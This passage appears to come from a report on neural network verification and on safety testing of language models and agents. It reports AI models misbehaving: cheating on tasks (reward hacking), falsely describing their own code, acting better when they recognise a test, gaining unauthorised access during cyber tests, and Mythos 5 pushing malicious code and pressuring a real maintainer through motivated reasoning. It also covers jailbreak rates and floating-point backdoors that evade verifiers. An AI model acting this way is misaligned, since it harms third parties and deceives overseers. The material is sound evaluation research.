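Here *x*₁ is between 0.9 and 1.1, and *x*₂ is between −0.1 and 0.1. The lowest value of *x*₁ − *x*₂ is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 and the highest is 1.2. The same limits apply to *x*₁ + *x*₂. Both expressions are always positive, so the ReLUs change nothing, and interval arithmetic puts *y* between 1.6 and 2.4.

The true range is narrower. Because *x*₂ cancels out, *y* equals 2*x*₁ and lies between 1.8 and 2.2. The network therefore meets a requirement that *y* exceed 1.7, but interval arithmetic can't certify this because its lower limit is 1.6. Reaching that limit would require *x*₂ to be 0.1 in one unit and −0.1 in the other at the same time.

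CROWN, a more precise method, tracks formulas instead of separate ranges. It carries *x*₁ − *x*₂ and *x*₁ + *x*₂ forward, adds them and gets the exact range. The difference between the two methods' results grows quickly with depth. When Vorobyov and Ilyushin replaced CROWN with interval arithmetic in parts of several networks, the final limits moved by up to 5.64 in a four-layer network and up to 792 in a six-layer one.

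CROWN is no longer exact when a unit could be either on or off. If the total can range from −1 to 3, the upper bound on the output is a straight line from 0 at −1 to 3 at 3. At a total of zero, this line allows an output of 0.75, although the real output is zero. A second line bounds the output from below, and a refinement called α-CROWN adjusts that line's slope for each unit to get the tightest result.

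If the limits are still too loose, branch and bound divides the problem and calculates new limits for each part. In the example, cutting the range of *x*₂ in half raises the lower limit on *y* from 1.6 to 1.7, which is not quite enough. Dividing the range into four pieces of width 0.05 gives a limit of 1.75 in every piece, which proves that *y* always exceeds 1.7. Dividing the inputs works well when there are only a few. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 input values, and halving the range of each would create 2³⁰⁷² pieces, so verifiers for images usually divide the problem by the states of undecided units instead. Given enough time, this gives a definite answer, as the exact methods do.

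### Randomised smoothing

Another way to get a certificate is to change the classifier into one that is easier to reason about. In randomised smoothing, the program makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to every pixel of each copy, runs the network on all of them and answers with the most frequent class. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ (sigma). Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that no change smaller than a radius *R* can alter the answer of this smoothed classifier:

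*R* = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(*p*A) − Φ⁻¹(*p*B))

*p*A is the probability that a noisy copy gets the most frequent class, and *p*B is the probability of the runner-up. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. For instance, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 because a normally distributed value has a 90% chance of being less than 1.28 standard deviations above its mean. With σ = 0.5, *p*A = 0.9 and *p*B = 0.1,

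*R* = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64

The radius applies to the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. For the 64 by 64 X-ray, changing all 4,096 pixels by 0.01 gives √4,096 × 0.01, also 0.64. This certificate therefore barely covers an attacker who can alter every pixel by 1%.

The proof works because a small change to the image only shifts the cloud of noisy copies. A shift of 0.64 is 1.28 standard deviations. Cohen and colleagues showed that, even for the least favourable network, such a shift cannot lower the share of copies classified as "pneumonia" from 90% to below 50%. The proof holds for networks of any size or design.

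The weak point is *p*A, which nobody can calculate exactly for a neural network. Cohen and colleagues estimated it from 100,000 noisy copies and used a cautious lower limit in the formula. If 90,000 copies come out as pneumonia, that limit is about 0.897 and the radius shrinks to about 0.63, so the certificate no longer quite covers the 1% change. An unlucky sample could still make the limit too high and the radius too large. With their settings, the chance of this is at most 0.1% per image, so 10,000 certificates could include about ten false ones.

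On ImageNet, the best smoothed classifiers tested were correct and certified for 49% of images at a radius of 0.5 and for 12% at a radius of 3. Each certificate took 110 seconds. Ordinary predictions need far fewer noisy copies of each image, but with 100 copies one classifier returned no prediction 12% of the time, and an attacker could make this happen more often. The guarantee applies only to the smoothed classifier, so a hospital that ran the plain network to save time would lose it.

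*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports computing certificates almost ten times faster and achieving much higher certified accuracy. The method replaces the network with a linear approximation around each image, so an assessor would want a proven limit on the approximation's error before relying on these figures.

### How large a network can be verified

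The annual competition VNN-COMP provides the best comparison of verifiers. The organisers run all the tools on rented computers of equal cost. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, and an incorrect result loses 150. The 2026 main track had 13 tools and 3,373 problems from 24 benchmarks, up from the 16 that Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) reported in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*.

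The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines CROWN-style limits with branch and bound on graphics processors. It solved 3,164 problems (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck came second, solving 3,108 problems with no incorrect results. A team at Stony Brook University created it in two months with the AI coding agent Claude Code. The winner's results on six benchmarks show how much difficulty varies.

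| Networks | Parameters | Problems | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Large image classifier (VGG16) | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| TinyImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
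| Traffic sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. VGG16 is the largest network in the table, but some of its problems allow a change to only one pixel. Transformers, the type of network behind language models, are much harder to verify because they multiply activations together and use other operations that straight lines approximate badly. The transformers in the competition were tiny, and the limit on each pixel was only 1/255. No tool proved any of the properties for the traffic signs. The shares of solved problems are not estimates of robust accuracy, because the organisers of several benchmarks removed images that a quick method could certify.

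The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, far more than the winner, but this result needs particular caution. The benchmark's designers had already removed the images for which they could find adversarial examples, so a false proof would probably go unnoticed. Ladner and colleagues warn that this benchmark may not reveal unsound verifiers. ACT also had ten incorrect results elsewhere.

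These proofs do not yet cover whole language models. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) proved limits for individual layers of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, but say that verifiers do not yet scale to the full model. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) certifies single attention layers, which combine information from different words, in versions of GPT-2, including one with 124 million parameters.

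*From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a black-box verifier may have to try every possible text up to the chosen length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or parts of words), there are about 10⁴⁷ texts of ten tokens, so faster computers would not remove the obstacle. A proof about all of them is feasible only if a compact rule describes the permitted texts. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) aims for a weaker guarantee, a proven limit on the probability of an unsafe output.

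### What the region and the property leave out

Most certificates for images cover a small region around one known image. A new patient's X-ray will fall outside all the regions that the assessor checked. In *Verification of the learned model*, Grese and Pasareanu describe a way to extend the coverage by grouping similar training examples with the same label and verifying a larger region around the centre of each group. The system can then check whether a new input falls inside a verified region before using the network's answer. Alternatively, the hospital could run the verifier on each new scan, if the network is small enough.

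Even then, a robustness certificate proves only that the answer stays the same. If the network mistakes a healthy lung for pneumonia, a verifier may well prove that it makes the same mistake for every similar image.

The property being proved can also be wrong. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) made small changes to images that altered the correct label, according to human judges, but stayed within the limits for which a network was provably robust. For example, a few extra strokes could turn a handwritten 3 into an 8. The network would still provably answer "3", so the proof would guarantee an error. A larger certified radius is therefore not always better, because a large enough region includes images with a different correct label.

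### From the verified model to the running program

A proof normally applies to a mathematical model in which numbers have unlimited precision, but a computer rounds after almost every operation. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, for example, 2²⁴ + 1 rounds back to 2²⁴, so 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0, while 64-bit arithmetic gives the correct answer of 1.

Szász and colleagues used this sum as a hidden switch in a network that reads handwritten digits. The network gave wrong answers whenever the sum came to 0. It was 98.11% accurate with 64-bit numbers and 0.11% accurate with 32-bit numbers. The researchers tested eight verifiers in ten configurations, and all of them missed a switch of this type.

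The order of additions also affects rounding. On the same graphics processor and with the same software, another of their networks was 0.11% accurate when it handled one image at a time and 98.11% accurate when it handled ten. The verifiers did detect that switch. None detected a subtler version, though that version never activated in the eight computing environments the researchers tried.

These attacks need a dishonest developer, so they matter most to an assessor who receives a network from an outside supplier. In an honestly built network, rounding should matter mainly when two scores are almost equal. Szász and colleagues offer no general remedy, but they suggest that a proof could cover the running program if the program always added numbers in the same order and the verifier used exactly the same order and precision.

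Verifiers themselves have bugs. In the 2026 competition, eight of the 13 tools produced at least one result that the organisers counted as incorrect or as lacking a valid counterexample. The winner had one such result, the fourth-placed tool had 94, and the last-placed tool had 955, partly because of a late bug in how it wrote out its counterexamples. Two benchmarks exist mainly to catch such errors. One consists of logic puzzles with known answers, translated into networks, and the other contains counterexamples hidden where PGD is unlikely to find them.

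Rounding complicates even the checking of counterexamples. In earlier years, the organisers accepted inputs slightly outside the permitted region, so one tool could correctly prove a property while another received credit for a counterexample to it. They now require the input to satisfy the original limits exactly, and they run the network on it themselves with a fixed version of the software. In the longer term, they want verifiers to produce proofs that a separate program can check.

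### Requirements that fit in a formula

Certificates are most useful when engineers can write down what the system must do. The classic example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. A prototype uses 45 small networks to choose among five pieces of advice, such as a strong right turn. Each network takes five inputs: the other aircraft's distance, direction and heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. One of the original ten properties is that the network must not advise that there is no conflict when the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching.

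This requirement covers whole ranges of distances, angles and speeds, so a single proof applies to every encounter within them, including ones that no test pilot or simulator has produced. An engineer can understand these quantities, and the property is close to what the engineer wants. Branch and bound is also practical because there are only five inputs. The original checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools each solved all 186 problems with a limit of 116 seconds per problem. The 47 counterexamples are as useful as the 139 proofs, because each is a specific encounter in which a prototype network breaks a rule.

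Collins Aerospace contributed networks that estimate how long an aircraft component will last. Besides robustness, the requirements include that the estimate moves in the expected direction when certain readings change, and that it stays within a given range under given conditions. Seven tools solved all 62 of these problems, 45 with proofs and 17 with counterexamples. There is no comparable formula for "this X-ray shows pneumonia", so verifiers of medical image classifiers can only check for stability around known examples.

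Even good formulas for a network may not fully cover the safety of the aircraft. The ten ACAS Xu properties cover the network's advice in a single situation, but each piece of advice changes the flight path and therefore the next situation. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) analysed the networks and the moving aircraft together and found the early prototype unsafe.

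## Testing language models and agents for harmful behaviour

Verifiers cannot yet handle a whole language model, and nobody has a formula for "harmful answer" that a verifier could check. Developers therefore give a model many requests or tasks and count how often it does something harmful. Anthropic explains in *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) that such tests help it decide whether a model is ready for release and which safeguards to add. When the company calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the model scored better on a particular set of tests.

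### One evaluation from start to finish

Before testing a chatbot that answers questions about medicines, evaluators have to define what counts as harm. Anthropic distinguishes users who ask for something harmful, such as instructions for hurting themselves, from users who mean no harm but could be hurt by a bad answer, such as the wrong dose of a drug. For this chatbot, the definition might cover any answer that helps someone take an overdose and any stated dose above the safe maximum. It should also grade severity, because a dose slightly over the limit is less dangerous than one ten times too high.

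Needless refusals are failures too. A chatbot that refuses every question never gives a dangerous answer, but it cannot tell a nurse the maximum dose of paracetamol. Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, guidance published with a grant programme, recommends measuring both dangerous answers and needless refusals, and stating exactly what counts as a pass.

The evaluators then write or collect prompts, the texts that the model will receive. They might choose 1,000 harmful requests and 1,000 harmless ones on similar subjects. Some prompts are single messages, and others are conversations in which the user builds up to the harmful request over several turns. It helps to keep the prompts private, because a model trained on them may have learned to handle only those prompts.

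Evaluators have to run each prompt several times, because a language model chooses its words partly at random and can give a safe answer on one run and a harmful one on the next. If a prompt has a 10% chance of producing a harmful answer, evaluators have a 10% chance of seeing one in a single run and about a 65% chance of seeing at least one in ten runs. They also have to use the right system prompt, the standing instructions that a company puts in front of every conversation with its chatbot, because results for the model without those instructions may not apply to the chatbot.

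Ten samples for each of 2,000 prompts make 20,000 answers, too many for most teams of experts to grade. Another language model usually grades them against written criteria, and people check a sample. The final report might give a rate of 1.2% for harmful answers and 4.5% for needless refusals, with margins of error that depend on the sample size. A developer can easily improve either rate by worsening the other, so neither means much alone. An average can also hide a concentrated weakness, as with the X-ray classifier that failed only on one hospital's scans. A rate of 1% may come from one prompt in a hundred that produces a harmful answer every time, and malicious users can share that prompt.

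### Errors in grading

Harmful answers are usually rare, and this makes a grader's mistakes more important than they look. Take 10,000 answers, of which 1% are harmful, and a grader that catches 90% of the harmful answers but also flags 2% of the harmless ones:

- 100 harmful answers × 0.90 = 90 correct flags
- 9,900 harmless answers × 0.02 = 198 false flags

The grader flags 288 of the 10,000 answers, or 2.88%. That is almost three times the true rate of 1%, and only 31% of the flagged answers are harmful. The false flags also make differences between models harder to detect. If a new version halves the true rate to 0.5%, the flagged share falls only from 2.88% to 2.44%.

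Evaluators who know the grader's error rates can correct for them:

true rate = (flagged share − false-flag rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-flag rate)

If a grader flags 2.88% of all answers, including 90% of the harmful ones and 2% of the harmless ones, the estimated share of harmful answers is (2.88% − 2%) ÷ (90% − 2%) = 1%. To estimate the grader's error rates, people have to regrade a sample that includes answers it did not flag. Small mistakes in these estimates matter. If the grader flags 2.5% of harmless answers but the evaluators believe it flags 2%, the formula gives 1.56% when the true share is 1%. The error rates may also change when the grader is used on a new model that writes differently.

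In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) had Claude assess each conversation right after responding. Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger AI classifier considered potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. If 1% of conversations were harmful, about 44% of the flags would be correct. Because the comparison is with another AI classifier, mistakes that both systems make don't show up in these figures.

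Human checks can also fail. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the blogger peralice (2026) describes skimming runs that an automated grader had marked as cheating and at first suspecting bugs in the grader. A closer look showed that the grader was right and that Claude Fable 5.2 had given a false account of the numbers in its own code.

### Red teaming

Testing a model on a fixed set of prompts is like testing an image classifier on a list of corruptions. In red teaming, which is closer to an adversarial attack, people or programs try to make the model misbehave and use its answers to adjust their approach until something works. A prompt that gets past a model's safeguards is called a jailbreak. As with attacks on images, failing to find a jailbreak does not prove that none exists.

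Companies pay outsiders to look for jailbreaks through bug bounties, and increasingly they automate the search. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of developing an internal method that finds jailbreaks related to chemical and biological weapons at least as well as all its bug bounty participants combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* lists the goal as completed in October, after a comparison with bounties that ran from April to September. Those bounties tested its biological weapons classifiers, which are separate programs that screen conversations for dangerous content.

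The number of attempts matters as much as the attackers' skill. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, runs public competitions with prizes for successful attacks. In its November 2026 competition, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages and made 157,308 successful attacks, or 2.8% of messages, according to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. Among the 24 ranked models, the success rate ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

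Only 1,179 participants, about a quarter, managed at least one break. Participants sent more than 1,200 messages each on average, and if every message had had the same 2.8% chance of success, anyone who sent 200 would almost certainly have succeeded at least once. Either a minority sent most of the messages or some people are much better at this than others, and probably both. The average success rate is therefore a poor measure of what a skilled and persistent attacker could do.

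### Agent tasks in a sandbox

An agent usually causes harm through its actions, so the test needs to give it something to act on. Evaluators build a sandbox, an isolated computing environment with files, tools and sometimes simulated people. They give the agent a task and record its steps as well as the result. Anthropic gives the example of a customer support agent, whose tests might cover refunds, cancellations and complaints that a human needs to handle. A safety test might add a warning or restriction that gets in the way of the task and check whether the agent respects it.

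The task should also be about as long as real work. OpenAI paused internal use of a long-running model after a series of incidents, then turned the failures into tests. It reports that improvements on these tests led to safer behaviour in actual use. This is a useful check on the tests, and few evaluations have one.

Sandboxes can fail to isolate the models being tested. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other people's systems during cybersecurity tests. The evaluators had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic's first search, through about 141,000 transcripts, found three of the cases but missed the set of transcripts containing the fourth. A later scan of about 481 million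 transcripts found no further cases of similar severity.

### Results from late 2026

Gray Swan also runs its own benchmarks on new models and keeps the test items private. Two measure the chance that a single jailbreak attempt gets help with chemical or biological weapons. A third measures how often an agent cheats on ordinary tasks (reward hacking), averaged over 25 scenarios. The most recently tested models, from 17 and 18 November 2026, scored as follows.

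| Model | Chemical weapons, breaks per attempt | Biological weapons, breaks per attempt | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | 8.0% |

Another new Google model, Gemini 4 Hydrogen, cheated in 18.6% of runs. Nobody attacked the agents in the cheating test, so those figures measure their behaviour on a normal assignment.

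The jailbreak figures are for a single attempt, but attackers usually try more than once. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need about 50 for an even chance of breaking GPT-6.2 Astra's chemical weapons safeguards, and about 12 for Gemini 4 Neon's. The competition results suggest that attempts are not independent, so these numbers are only a rough guide. An attacker who broke the safeguards would also not necessarily be able to build a weapon.

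Developers publish their own results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two forms in which the company releases its largest model. Fable is open to everyone and has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, while approved organisations can apply for Mythos.

Anthropic's cards from June to September 2026 do not show steady improvement. In June, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 rarely refused harmless requests but handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than before. In July, it found Claude Opus 5 comparable to the earlier Opus 4.8, with one of the lowest rates of needless refusal of any recent model. In the September card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reported that the model still rarely refused harmless requests but gave undesirable answers to single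 harmful messages somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. In longer conversations, it did about as well as Mythos 5.

Both the June and the September cards report that the system prompt on claude.ai, Anthropic's chat website, improved the model's behaviour. A company that builds a product on the same model with a different system prompt cannot count on this improvement, and should test the model with its own prompt.

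### Why scores from different tests are hard to compare

GPT-6.1 Terra had a break rate of 0.3% per attempt in Gray Swan's November competition, and GPT-6.2 Astra has a break rate of 1.4% on the chemical weapons benchmark. Although both figures come from the same company, they don't show that Terra is almost five times as resistant. An attempt in the competition is one user message, whereas the benchmark includes attacks that take several turns. The attackers and the harmful requests also differ.

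The differences between organisations are larger. In *EvalSafetyGap*, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) reviewed 373 studies of language model evaluation and safety and compiled public evidence on ten leading models, drawn from system cards, safety reports and independent tests. They found no comprehensive safety protocol that anyone had applied consistently to all ten models. Organisations assume different attackers, allow different numbers of attempts, use different judges and report results differently.

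Ulurmak and Kurban recorded each attack result together with the model, the judge, the attacker's access and the number of attempts. They did not compare figures from protocols so different that they measured different quantities, or treat a high success rate as stronger evidence if the judge or the number of attempts was unclear. They kept capability, behaviour under attack and openness about governance separate, because a single safety score would let strength in one hide weakness in another. They call the ten-model audit exploratory and do not use it to rank the models.

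Small differences in results may be noise even within one protocol. Ulurmak and Kurban cite a review of 445 papers on benchmarks, only 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, recommends treating a safety evaluation like a laboratory experiment and asking which claims the measurement supports. Gray Swan's figures support the claim that GPT-6.2 Astra resists one set of attacks better than Gemini 4 Neon does, but not the claim that Astra is the safer model for a hospital.

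### Models that recognise a test

A test predicts how a model will behave in use only if the model behaves the same way during the test. That has become doubtful because models can increasingly tell when they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) reports OpenAI's statement that its newer models often notice tests. Models can recognise a test from inconsistent data or unrealistic tool responses.

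Models from several companies can recognise when they are being tested. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model worked out which web-search benchmark it was taking and decrypted the answers. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American ones within a few months. Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, attributes the finding to Neo Research and names Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro among the models.

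A model that notices it is being tested may not behave differently, so researchers have tried to measure the effect directly. peralice took a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat and added one line identifying it as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The share of runs in which Fable 5.2 cheated fell from 34% to 7%. For Fable 5.1 it went from 57% to 53%, little or no change. The experiment took a couple of days and used a single environment. peralice calls the results very tentative, but they suggest that a low cheating rate for Fable 5.2 in a recognisable test may not carry over to real work.

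An OpenAI study, *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), found a gap in the opposite direction. It compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six behaved worse in the safety tests than in comparable situations in real use. Telling the agents that they were in a test made no significant difference. Telling them what the test was for improved their results substantially, and giving them a false purpose made them substantially worse. The gaps were largest in the models that most often stated a wrong purpose in their reasoning. For example, an agent might take a restriction to be part of a test of persistence and look for a way around it.

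So evaluation awareness can make a model look safer or less safe than it is, depending on what the model thinks the test is about. An assessor needs to know the size and direction of the effect for the particular model. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), cheema complains that the system card for Mythos 5.2 gives almost no information about either. The card does give a score, based partly on the model's internal activations, for how often awareness of a test shaped a real choice by the model. The score for Mythos 5.2 was 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

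### The Mythos 5 incident and its replay

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested the hacking abilities of several models that had internet access and whose safeguards against cyber misuse were turned off. During the test, Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and used fake accounts to pressure its maintainer, who had nothing to do with the test. According to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), no real-world harm resulted.

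Lagonsin (2026) reported in *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions* that AISI reviewed 122 runs of seven models and found 19 out-of-scope actions in 10 of the runs. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs.

During the attack, Mythos 5 had described the maintainer as a simulated character. If this was an honest mistake, better information should have stopped it from attacking. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested this at AISI by replaying the incident in a simulation. When the record of an agent's work on a long task grows too long, the software replaces it with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and made up to 16 additions to it, which stated or implied that the maintainer was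 a real person unconnected with the test and that the internet was real. They then let the model continue from the edited summary.

Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample, even with all 16 additions. After about four additions, though, it usually answered correctly when asked separately whether the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 samples. The explicit prohibition had a large effect, while facts about the victim had no visible effect. The gap between the model's answers and its actions is a strong reason for assessors to watch what an agent does rather than rely on asking what it considers acceptable.

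Of the six other models in this part of the study, all but Opus 5.5 showed a similar gap. The size of the gap depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, there was clear evidence of a gap only for Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

Järviniemi and colleagues believe that Mythos 5 engaged in "motivated reasoning". It often gave reasons that did not support its conclusion. For instance, it took a file meant for AI coding assistants as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, though human programmers use such files too. All the clearly invalid reasons favoured the view that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable. Mythos 5 gave more invalid reasons than less capable Claude models did, so lack of ability is a poor explanation. The researchers suspect that training rewarded finishing tasks too strongly, but they had no access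 to the training process and call their evidence indirect.

They also ran eight models through 100 new simulated scenarios in which a model is stuck on a cybersecurity task and could attack an uninvolved third party to get further.

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver an attack | Main reason it gave for stopping short |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
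| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5's zero is the less reassuring of the two, because the model mostly stopped when the attack proved too difficult, and a more capable model with the same inclinations might go through with it. GPT-5.5 and Mythos 5.1 also frequently continued the attack in the replay of the original incident, where the preparations were already complete, so a low rate in one set of scenarios does not guarantee a low rate in another.

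A model's beliefs about its situation can distort the results in the table in two ways. If a model believes its surroundings are simulated, it may attack because it expects no real victim, and the test then overestimates the danger. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, so its 32% rate is difficult to interpret. If a model suspects that its own conduct is being tested, it may behave better than usual, and the test then underestimates the danger. Mythos 5 raised that suspicion in only 2% of runs, while newer Claude models did so much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore cannot say whether the newer models' low rates reflect better behaviour or better recognition of tests.

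Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators not to dismiss bad behaviour just because a model has said that its environment is simulated, since some models say the same in real use. Mythos 5, for example, said that a real person was simulated.

### Testing with real conversations

Building a test from real use can make it harder to recognise. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a paper from OpenAI, describes a method that replays the opening parts of anonymised conversations with a recently released model, using a new model instead. This also addresses the risk that invented prompts leave out important situations or misrepresent ordinary use. Because the replays come from what people asked an earlier model, they may miss uses that only become possible with the new one.

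Outside assessors can rarely use this approach because, as OpenAI acknowledges, user conversations are private and developers usually cannot share them with independent researchers. Assessors can ask the developer to publish comparisons like Hsu and Arnesen's, but they will generally have to trust the underlying data.

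## What a test without failures shows

Suppose an evaluator sends a language model 520 harmful requests, the number in the widely used public set AdvBench, and the model handles all of them safely. The model may never give harmful answers, or it may give them too rarely for one to appear in 520 requests. The result doesn't show which is true, but it limits how high the failure rate could plausibly be.

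### The rule of three

Let *p* be the probability that the model fails on any one request. Assume that the requests are independent, so that a failure on one makes a failure on the next neither more nor less likely. The model gets through one request with probability 1 − *p*, through two with probability (1 − *p*)², and through *n* with probability

P(no failures) = (1 − *p*)ⁿ

A model that fails 1% of the time has a 0.5% chance of getting through 520 requests without a failure, while one that fails 0.1% of the time has a 59.4% chance. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calls this chance the false-certification probability and calculates it for a range of test sizes.

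| True failure rate | 250 trials | 520 trials | 2,100 trials | 10,000 trials | 100,000 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 8.1% | 0.5% | <0.1% | <0.1% | <0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 77.9% | 59.4% | 12.2% | <0.1% | <0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 97.5% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | <0.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.8% | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

To turn a clean result into an upper limit, look for the rate at which such a result would have only a 5% chance:

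(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* · ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small rates, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*, which is known as the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* for surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication, provided they have treated more than 30 patients. For 520 trials, the rule gives 0.58% and the exact calculation gives 0.57%, or one in 174.

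Evaluators usually say that the rate is below 0.57% "with 95% confidence". This means that if the true rate were any higher, the test would have had at most a 5% chance of finding no failures. It doesn't mean that the rate has a 95% probability of being below 0.57%, because that probability also depends on what the evaluator had reason to believe before the test. The limit is quite high for a popular service. At a rate of 0.5%, which the test does not rule out, a chatbot that received a million similar requests a day would give about 5,000 harmful answers a day.

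Grading errors raise the limit further. If the grader catches only 90% of harmful answers, the 0.57% limit applies only to those it would catch, so the limit for all harmful answers is 0.57% ÷ 0.9, or about 0.64%.

### How far a clean result should shift an opinion

Kaur also asks how much a clean result should change an assessor's mind. The calculation compares two hypotheses, that the model fails at an unacceptable rate *p*ᵤ or at a lower, acceptable rate *p*ₛ. The likelihood ratio is the chance of a clean result under the unacceptable rate divided by its chance under the acceptable one:

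likelihood ratio = [(1 − *p*ᵤ) ÷ (1 − *p*ₛ)]ⁿ

A test without failures is substantial evidence about common failures but very weak evidence about rare ones. In a test of 520 requests, a system with a failure rate of 0.1% has a 59.4% chance of a clean result, and one with a rate of 0.05% has a 77.1% chance. The ratio of these chances is 0.77, so an assessor who considered the two rates equally likely before the test should lower the probability of the higher one only from 50% to 44%. With rates of 1% and 0.5%, the ratio is 0.07 and the probability drops from 50% to about 7%.

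Kaur calculates how many independent trials an evaluator needs for different purposes. In the last two rows, the alternative to each rate is half that rate.

| Purpose of the test | Rate of 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep false certification below 5% | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 |
| Reduce the odds of the higher rate tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 |
| Reduce those odds a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 |

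The choice of row depends on what is at stake. A regulator who starts from even odds, and considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as delaying unnecessarily, needs the hundredfold reduction. If no more than 100,000 trials are feasible, a clean result cannot halve the odds for failure rates below about 1.4 in 100,000. For harms that may be this rare, Kaur advises developers to look for other kinds of evidence instead of building larger benchmarks.

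Kaur adds that for 520 requests and failure rates above about 0.13%, a test with no failures is stronger evidence than a single failure. This is correct but easy to misread, because a single failure doesn't always count against the model. If the two candidate rates are 1% and 0.5%, an evaluator would expect about five failures at the higher rate and about three at the lower, so a single failure also favours the lower rate, though less strongly than no failures would. If the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, one failure counts against the model and multiplies the odds of the higher rate by 1.54.

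### Eight test suites

Kaur applied these calculations to eight well-known test suites, which have between 250 and 2,100 items. Seven have at least the 299 items needed to keep the chance of false certification below 5% when the failure rate is 1 in 100. None has the 2,995 needed when the rate is 1 in 1,000, and at 1 in 10,000 the largest would need 14 times as many items as it has.

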